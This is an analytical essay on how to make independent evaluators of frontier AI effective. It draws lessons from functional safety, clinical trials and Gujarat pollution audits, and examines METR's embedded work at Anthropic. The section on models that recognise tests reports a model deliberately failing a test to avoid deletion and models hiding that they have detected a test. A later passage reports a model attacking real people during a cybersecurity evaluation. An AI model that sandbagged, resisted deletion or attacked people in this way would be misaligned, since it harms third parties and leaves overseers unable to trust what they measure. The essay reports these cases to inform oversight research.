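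Neither case shows what happens in the hardest situation, when a company hears in private that its most valuable drug may be killing people and the evidence is still open to dispute. The lecturers' remark that sponsors almost always accept advice is encouraging, but most recommendations are to continue as planned, and sponsors lose nothing by accepting those. A better test would count only the recommendations that sponsors had a strong financial reason to reject.

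## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and which do not?

Functional safety and clinical trials both leave much of the control with the company being overseen. The company usually picks the overseer and pays for the work, and it makes the final decision.

| | Functional safety | Clinical trials |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers oversight | The harm a failure could cause, or the SIL; novelty and complexity call for more independence | A risk of death or serious illness, vulnerable patients, or little experience with the treatment |
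| Who chooses the overseer | The company | The sponsor or its steering committee |
| Who pays | The company, as employer or client | The sponsor |
| What the overseer sees | All relevant staff, records, equipment and tools | The comparison between treatment groups, which the sponsor does not see |
| What it may publish | Normally nothing; its report goes to the company | Nothing during the trial; the sponsor gets a recommendation |
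| Who decides | The company | The sponsor |
| Who oversees the overseer | Varies by industry; carmakers go by reputation | FDA, which can ask for the charter beforehand and the records afterwards |

The overseers themselves receive little oversight in either field, although UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, commented on the templates that The 61508 Association (2023) publishes for assessing safety software.

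The fields differ in how they protect the overseer from the company. In functional safety, the assessor must be more independent when the hazard is greater. Once appointed, the assessor sees the same evidence as the engineers and can argue with them about it throughout the project. In clinical trials, the committee must be about equally independent whatever the drug, and the rules control what the sponsor learns and when.

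Nobody can keep results from an AI developer in this way. It builds the model, uses it every day and runs most of the tests, so it will often know about a dangerous result before any outsider does and have time to prepare its case. Evaluators can keep a few things secret, such as their test questions, but the information barrier that makes FDA comfortable with sponsors paying trial committees is mostly missing. A developer that expects a bad result also has more opportunity to use its money to influence evaluators. AI evaluators therefore need more financial and managerial independence than trial committees have.

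### No control group and no single decision

A trial committee has a control group, outcomes chosen beforehand and one main decision to advise on. AI evaluators can borrow this design for narrow questions, as they do in uplift studies. But they can't compare a world with the model to one without it, and they have to judge the worst outcomes before any has occurred. The developer also faces several decisions: whether to keep training the model, let staff use it, give it more permissions, sell it to selected customers or release it to everyone. Evidence that justifies one of these steps may not justify the next.

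Evaluators often measure what a model can do instead. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued early on, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that such tests set only a lower limit on a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a computer has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to get it to succeed. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave it different scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

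With a stopping boundary, an AI developer can therefore promise in advance to hold back any model that crosses a dangerous threshold, but a model that stays below it may still be dangerous. This is mainly a measurement problem, since even the most independent evaluator would have found 5% with the original scaffolding. Technical independence helps a little, because a developer that hopes for a low score has less reason to keep looking for better scaffolding.

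### Hazards nobody has listed

The assessor of a gas detector knows what it is for and can work from a list of ways it could fail. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that frontier AI, unlike a conventional tool, can serve many purposes. Evaluators can't write a test for a danger they haven't thought of. Barnett and Thiergart, for example, imagine a language model that has also trained on genetic data and spots biological threats that people have missed.

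Moving the evaluator further from the developer does little about this. Evaluators need technical independence, including from each other. A biosecurity specialist and a professional hacker who each choose their own questions will probably think of more dangers than two firms that run the same agreed tests.

Assessors in functional safety already have a modest version of this freedom. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the IEC 61508 standard for American mines. Under its guidance, the assessor selects tests of the system and watches the company run them.

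### Models that change, and models at work before release

In the mining guidance, an assessment covers one make and model of machine at one mine. The assessor later checks changes to the software and, where possible, changes in how the mine uses the machine. For the highest of its three safety levels, the guidance strongly recommends a follow-up every six months by an assessor as independent as the original one.

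Frontier models change faster than mining machines. On 23 September 2026, METR recorded its observations of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It was unpaid and relied on queries to the model and some information from Anthropic. When METR (2026) published its summary on 9 November, it referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. A standing arrangement can keep results current, which making the evaluator more independent can't do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

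Developers also use models internally before releasing them. IEC 61508 requires an assessment before the hazard is present, which for a frontier model could mean long before launch. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model acts against its makers' intentions. For misalignment that is already known or appears only in some contexts, the company thinks its own use of the model is more likely than customers' use to lead to a catastrophe. An evaluation timed for the public launch would come after much of that internal use.

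Managerial independence is especially important when a company uses a model internally, because the people who would have to restrict the model may be the ones whose research it speeds up. An evaluator therefore shouldn't report only to them. The evaluator also needs earlier access to the model. In Britain this access depends on the developer's goodwill, because AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

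### Models that recognise the test

A frontier model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In this respect it resembles the patients in a drug trial more than the drug, whose chemistry is the same whether or not anyone is studying it. Trials blind patients because being studied can affect how they respond, but nobody has a reliable way to keep a model from detecting a test.

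O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* defines its title as a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model with this ability may deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or act more cooperatively than it would in ordinary use. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the right answers, then deliberately submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

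Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's account of its checks on unreleased models, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The paper behind that account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

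The 96% doesn't show how often the model behaved differently as a result. It would also be less worrying if the model wondered about tests just as often during ordinary work. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring an effect. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

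Testers also can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has identified a test. O'Brien cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

More independence would not stop models from suspecting that they are being tested. AISI answers to a government and not to Anthropic, and the model still suspected its tests. The evaluator's identity may also affect the result. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied whom they appeared to be talking to. When the person seemed to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but an employee and an outsider could run the same test and see slightly different behaviour. Evaluators could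 check for this by repeating tests under several identities.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model thinks the scene is simulated. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety when the model suspects a simulation, because it may be behaving well only for the test.

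The remedy has to be better measurement, which *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls urgent for AI safety in general. Researchers disagree about what evaluators should examine. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators should sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. O'Brien wants evaluators to examine the model's internal workings, which could make it matter less whether the model knows it is being tested. Evaluators would need the developer's cooperation for most of this, so a rule that kept them out of the company to secure their independence would make the measurement worse.

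### Does novelty call for more distance?

IEC 61508 steers companies towards a more independent assessor when a design is new, complex or unfamiliar. Intertek explains that, in general, increasing independence with risk protects against people confirming their own beliefs. Frontier models are new in most of the ways the standard lists, and every new model also lacks a service history, which Sammarco and Fries add as another factor.

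Developers partly fill that gap with the record of earlier models. In its August report, Anthropic claims that experience with its previous models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Under the mining guidance, assessors can reuse old results only if they also assess the effect of whatever has changed. Applied to AI, the rule on novelty would call for an outside organisation to do the assessment after each large jump in capability, even for uses where the likely harm was moderate.

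The best argument against this rule is that it would bring in outsiders when a technology is new and they know least about it. Thousands of engineers understand an ordinary shutdown valve, but the people who understand a new frontier model are mostly those who built it. The IET, a British engineering institution, expects an expert safety assessor to know how systems have failed and to be able to work in novel situations. Frontier AI has only a short history of failures to learn from. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, and very few organisations could assemble one. A poorly informed outsider might also do harm by approving a model, because people would trust the approval.

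This is a good reason to let evaluators work on site, but a weak one for letting the developer employ them. IEC 61508 defines an independent organisation by its separate management and resources, which doesn't prevent its staff from working at the developer's offices. An outside evaluator can learn the system there while someone other than the developer sets their tasks and salary. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She may be right about the danger, but the developer's own employees also form friendships at the company, and they have a boss there too.

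In the mining guidance, the assessor's report lists any safety claims that lack sufficient support. Likewise, if the shortage of knowledge leaves an AI evaluator unable to tell whether a model is safe, the evaluator should report the developer's safety claim as unsupported rather than accept it.

### What survives

Neither system can be copied whole, but a few of their principles hold up for frontier AI:

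- Independence should increase with the possible harm and with how unfamiliar the model is. It should come from a separate employer, budget and reporting line, and not from keeping the evaluator ignorant.
- The evaluator should see at least as much of the relevant evidence as the developer does. Safety assessors have a right to this, and trial committees see more than the sponsor.
- Both sides should agree before testing which results would count against the model. Crossing a threshold is then a reason to stop, but staying below it is not proof of safety.
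- Assessment should begin before risky internal use and resume whenever the model or its use changes substantially.
- A serious warning should reach someone other than the people who want the launch. Boeing's representatives didn't always pass their concerns to the FAA. The monitoring board for AstraZeneca's vaccine trial told government agencies as well as the company, and one of them publicly questioned the company's figures the next day.

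## What should evaluators be able to see and publish?

An evaluator needs to examine the model, read the developer's own test results and have enough time to use both if it is to see as much as the developer does. A developer can grant one of these and withhold another, so *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes model access, model information and evaluation time separately, then combines them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

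### Three levels of access

Evaluators with black-box access can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's internal workings directly.

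| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, read its chain of thought, use versions without safety training, switch off its safety filters | Risky topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, brief statements about internal test results, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
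| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, see its word probabilities, see how its safety filters respond | Also the methods behind the internal tests and the settings the model runs with | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal states, fine-tune it towards any goal they choose | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

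The level of access matters most when a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused because of its safety training, been prompted poorly, or failed on purpose. Deeper access helps evaluators rule out more of these explanations.

At AL1, evaluators can largely rule out refusals by testing a version of the model without safety training, and the chain of thought may expose a deliberate failure. But they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so they will probably find only obvious weaknesses. They also can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, because black-box methods can't reliably find one.

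At AL2, evaluators can fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks. If it still fails, poor prompting is a less likely explanation, and the result is closer to an upper limit on what the model can do. Access to word probabilities helps evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions may need tens of thousands of tries to see it, while one who can read the probabilities may be able to estimate the risk from far fewer.

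AL3 offers the most help against a model that hides its abilities, because evaluators can search its internal states for patterns associated with lying, although even AL3 can't rule out a danger that nobody thought to look for. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless until its release. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but its argument fits the evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. However, as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The evidence that these methods work comes from models anyone can download.

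Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when, for example, the decision to deploy a much more capable model depends on the results. They read the EU's code of practice as requiring at least AL1, and they think developers could offer AL2 today. Evaluators often get less access than this, and especially less time. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

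When time is short, evaluators usually can't rerun failed tests or design new ones, and extra documents help little if nobody can read them. A developer with a tight schedule could partly compensate by sharing the model's word probabilities, which give firmer results from fewer samples. But one kind of access can't always replace another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find by questioning a model, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset.

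### Preventing leaks

Deeper access helps evaluators avoid false alarms as well as missed dangers, because they can repeat a surprising test and learn how the developer got its results. But it also gives them more to leak or misuse. Someone who fine-tunes a model and attacks its filters learns how to get around its safeguards. Word probabilities can reveal design details, such as the model's size. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safety training to help carry out a cyberattack.

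Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods other industries already use. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run some white-box tools through a controlled interface. The developer can show them sensitive documents in a secure room on its premises, give them accounts that expire automatically, and log which files they open. It can also divide the work so that nobody sees more than their task requires.

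Anthropic supplied METR's team with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Working on Anthropic's devices can keep sensitive files off METR's own computers, but a developer could also use such devices to see what an evaluator is investigating.

METR also limits what its own staff can see. In its account of how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) says that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. They refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations. Restricting access means that fewer colleagues can check the analysis, so mistakes that others would have caught may go unnoticed.

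METR has reason to be careful, because attackers who can't break into a large developer might try a small nonprofit that holds some of the same secrets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026).

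Secure rooms and devices protect files better than ideas. METR's pilot study of internal AI agents involved four competing developers, and a researcher could remember a useful training method without copying anything. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could inadvertently pass on such knowledge. A non-disclosure agreement would forbid this, but a developer would struggle to prove where a rival's idea came from.

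### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's access to Anthropic is the deepest outside access to a frontier developer that the public knows much about. It had two overlapping parts, an assessment that began in August 2026 and a broader arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October.

Under the October arrangement, six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that their access is nearly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment team, which is close to what the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for. According to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic may require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety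 work because some details would help malicious actors and others were commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR expected.

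METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Its access to models was below AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale. But it saw company records, which none of the scale's three levels covers because the levels describe tests of a model and METR was studying a company.

METR published its results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the overall speed-up.

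The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

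METR also drew on this access in forming its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that had read only the public report would have had less reason to doubt Anthropic's position. An early warning is useful because it gives people time to prepare, but the public learned of METR's view almost four months after 15 July.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the November assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

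These gaps matter more than they would in a report on a simple test, because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR acknowledged that they have to do so "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

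Anthropic's reason is credible, because evidence that a company has found a way to speed up its research may also show rivals how to do it, which would harm safety as well as Anthropic's profits. But the same reason could justify withholding nearly all the evidence on this subject, and Anthropic alone decided how far it applied. METR's readers got its conclusions but much less evidence than Anthropic had said evaluators would share.

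### The charge of familiarity

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. As evidence of closeness, Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

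Gyges wrote about these ties in September, a month before Anthropic announced the desks and devices, so embedding did not create them. Keeping METR out of Anthropic's offices would not remove them, but daily contact could strengthen them. METR has already described how its relationships with companies affect its work.

In its early 2026 pilot study of internal AI agents, METR said that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the study's design and some smaller judgements. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stood by its conclusions, and a reader can accept that but still suspect that several borderline omissions, each reasonable by itself, made the companies look better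 than they should.

Other evidence counts against the charge. In its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, published in May, METR also caught the company counting a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. METR then wrote an updated review to cover Anthropic's planned changes to the report. It still published the original review and recommended that version to readers, which an evaluator that wanted mainly to please the company would not have done.

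The record therefore suggests that closeness has affected which minor details METR leaves out more than it has affected METR's main conclusions. The October arrangement is too recent to show how people will judge their hosts after a year of sharing an office. An evaluator could guard against any resulting bias by having embedded staff collect the evidence and outside colleagues write the verdict, as a clinical trial separates the statistician who prepares the data from the committee that votes. The outside colleagues would need to see confidential material, so METR would have to loosen some of the divisions that protect against leaks.

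Gyges's point about staffing is harder to answer. Two and a half people could ask Anthropic good questions for eleven weeks, but they could not watch everything the company did with its models.

### From access to evidence

Think tanks and lawyers have raised broader doubts about what the new arrangements will achieve. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its objection in the title and asks how to ensure that outsiders' results are useful. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

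METR's assessment gives some support to both. METR had weeks of access to the company and still could not settle how much of the speed-up came from AI, because the data allowed more than one answer. Readers of the assessment had even less information. However, the access gave outsiders facts they would not otherwise have had, such as the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates. This is more than token oversight, but it depends on a company that can refuse requests for information and remove most of the answers from the published report.

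More access would not solve all of this. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

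Evaluators disagree about what they should produce once they have inside access. Apollo wants them to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This gives readers a clear answer and stops the developer from falling back on vague assurances. Cotra objects that developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too broad and imprecise to verify cleanly, and argues that evaluators should instead test their own hypotheses, as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

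Cotra gives three reasons for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. Companies could learn safety methods from each other in enough detail to copy them, which is difficult to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. This partly addresses the concern about familiarity, because readers who can see the evidence have less need to worry about personal ties between evaluators and developers.

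METR came close to this ideal in August 2026, when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. It explained its methods in an appendix, though it did not share its prompts or code. Cotra, who works at METR, says a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as Cotra can. Readers are much less able to interpret the November assessment.

Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, while Anthropic removed evidence to prevent that. The subject matter explains some of this difference. Everyone benefits if competitors learn most safety methods, such as better ways to monitor their agents. But when the danger is fast progress itself, competitors may be able to use a description of the danger to go faster. A developer therefore has a much better case for redacting research methods than for redacting the failures of its safeguards.

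### Who decides what to remove

Developers and evaluators could settle disputes over publication in several ways, some of which they could combine.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | Developers are more willing to open their files | It can remove evidence that merely embarrasses it |
| The developer can withhold material only for a limited time | Outsiders can eventually check the evaluator's judgement | The evidence may appear too late to influence a release |
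| A neutral arbiter decides | Neither side judges its own case | One more person learns the secrets, and the decision takes time |
| The board or a regulator gets the full report | Someone with power over the developer sees the evidence | The public still has to trust people who have read it |

When the developer decides what can be published, the details of the contract matter a lot. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. In the November assessment, Anthropic could remove non-public facts but not METR's main conclusions. Letting evaluators disclose redactions places little burden on a developer and helps readers see where to be careful, but the right to disclose should cover every cut. In the pilot study, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so companies removed some supporting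 details without readers knowing.

An evaluator can also review the developer's redactions of its own documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on an unredacted version and covered the redactions planned for the public one. An evaluator with both texts can tell the public whether the missing parts would change a reader's understanding of the risk report. This kind of review works less well when the developer redacts the evaluator's own report, because the evaluator is then a party to any dispute over the redactions.

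Time limits can apply to the developer's review or to the redactions. In the pilot, companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but were not asked to approve it. A deadline like this stops a developer from delaying bad news until after a launch. Redactions can also expire. Scores from an unreleased model probably lose much of their commercial value once a better model is on sale, so an evaluator might publish them after a few months. A training method could stay valuable for longer. Publishing redacted evidence after a release can't undo the release, but it would let readers check whether the evaluator had judged well, and evaluators who expected that check would have a reason to be careful.

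A neutral arbiter would be most useful for the few passages on which the developer and evaluator can't agree. They could name someone in the contract before the work begins, when neither knows which findings will be awkward. The arbiter would need to understand both the technology and the market, and would need not to depend on the developer for future work. The FRONTIER Act would give the government a similar role, allowing it to rule that a developer's redactions had gone too far.

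The case for sending the full report to a board or regulator is strongest when the developer's reason for secrecy is competition. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reason to keep the evidence out of a public report, but not to keep it from a regulator that can store it securely. A board committee is easier to set up because it requires no new law, though its members have a duty to the company and may share its optimism. A regulator is more independent, but the report will do little good unless someone there has the expertise to question it.

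The best arrangement would probably give a regulator the full text, send disputed redactions to an arbiter, and set an expiry date for each one. The evaluator should always be free to publish its overall conclusion and to describe the limits on what it saw. If the developer could remove those, the public might mistake a heavily edited report for a reassuring one.

Rules on redaction also achieve little if the developer can stop the report altogether. In METR's pilot, each company could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. All four companies stayed, but under such terms readers would never learn about a company that left after seeing a bad result. An evaluator can prevent this by announcing who is taking part before the work starts, or by keeping the right to say that a company withdrew.

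## Who should pay evaluators?

An evaluator with deep access and a firm right to publish may still hesitate to criticise the company that pays it. The usual safeguard, as at OpenAI and in the FRONTIER Act, is a fee that doesn't depend on the result. This stops developers from openly paying for a favourable finding, but they can still influence findings in several other ways.

### How a fixed fee can still bias a finding

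Suppose a firm charges a developer $2 million for an evaluation and hopes to do five more at the same price. A harsh report wouldn't affect the current fee, but it could cost the firm $10 million in later work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on one company's regular contracts. According to the paper, research on financial auditing shows that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour.

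Access can have the same effect even without payment. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed free use of companies' models among the organisation's conflicting incentives. Several companies provided it year-round for METR's general research as well as for evaluations. A company that took offence at a report could therefore disrupt unrelated work by withdrawing access.

A developer's choice of evaluator can bias the public record even if no evaluator changes a finding. If four honest firms disagree about how much evidence it takes to call a model dangerous, a developer that knows their past reports can hire the one that requires the most. That firm will publish what it believes, and the public will get a more reassuring answer than the other three would have given.

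Whoever pays an evaluator usually sets its budget too. An evaluator with money for only a week of tests will probably find less than one with money for two months, even if both are equally honest. The payer's influence also matters more in AI evaluation than in clinical trials, where the sponsor pays the monitoring committee but can't see the results the committee reviews.

### The Gujarat experiment

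The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They knew of no earlier reform that had addressed the basic problem that a firm can buy a favourable report when it hires its own auditor.

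Gujarat's High Court had created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and reported to both the plant and the regulator. The system already had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and one that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

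These rules did not produce honest audits. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (then about $210 to $320), although a thorough audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000. Auditors who charged so little probably skipped many of the measurements. Many of the most reputable firms had cut back on auditing or given it up because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

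The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, while the others went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new system differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors. In the first year they received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $960) per plant, while plants in the old system that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 on average.
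- Technical staff from other institutions measured the pollution again after a random 20% of visits, typically about six days later. The auditors knew this might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

The re-checks showed that false reporting was widespread under the old system. For particles in the smoke from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The re-checks found only 19% of readings in that range, and the true levels were generally higher. Under the new system, auditors reported 39% of readings in that range, against 14% in the re-checks. Overall, the new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit, a fall of 23 percentage points.

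Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their wastewater scored around 150 milligrams per litre on a standard measure of organic pollution, compared with about 300 for the other plants. Particle levels in their smoke averaged under 200 parts per million, compared with over 250 for the others, though the limit was 150. Across all pollutants, the average reduction was 0.21 standard deviations, and it came from the dirtiest plants.

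Proper audits and re-checks cost about $580 more per plant each year. Duflo and colleagues valued the reduction in pollution at roughly $7,275 per plant, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule out the possibility that the reform had no net benefit to society.

The researchers also tested whether more frequent government inspections would help. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year at the plants they selected, and the regulator cited those plants for violations more than twice as often. But it did not impose significantly more costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly. These preliminary results suggest that extra visits achieve little if the visits rarely lead to a penalty or if the regulator already knows who the worst polluters are.

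### What AI evaluation could copy

The experiment can't show which change made auditors more honest. Auditors in the new system were randomly assigned to plants, paid from the pool, given a higher fee and made subject to possible re-checks, all at once. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the re-checks, so comparing the two years wouldn't isolate the bonus's effect.

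The parts may also depend on one another. The researchers argue that an auditor whom the plant did not choose has less reason to cheat, so a smaller reward is enough to keep that auditor honest. AI developers that set up a common pool but still chose their own evaluators would copy only part of what worked, and they might get none of the benefit.

A central pool and a fee large enough for thorough work would be the easiest parts to copy, while random assignment would be harder. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use, and any of them could measure smoke. But only a few organisations evaluate frontier models for catastrophic risks, and a biosecurity specialist can't replace an expert on deceptive models. An evaluator may also need months to learn a developer's systems, and frequent reassignment would waste that knowledge. A neutral body could instead choose the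 evaluator itself, or draw lots among those qualified to answer a particular question.

Re-checks would work for some AI tests. A second team could rerun a benchmark or review the same activity logs. But nobody has a way to measure whether a model would undermine human control that is comparable to measuring the particles in smoke. If a fund paid bonuses for accuracy on that question, it would in practice have to reward evaluators for agreeing with one another, and the first evaluator to notice a new danger would look inaccurate. Bonuses therefore suit only tests whose answers can be checked.

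AI evaluators may also need the reform less than Gujarat's auditors did. Large institutions, mostly non-profits, audited the state's biggest polluters, and the researchers suspected that these auditors cared more about their reputations and had less reason to distort results. But the researchers had no data on those audits, and METR has acknowledged that its relationships with companies influenced smaller judgements.

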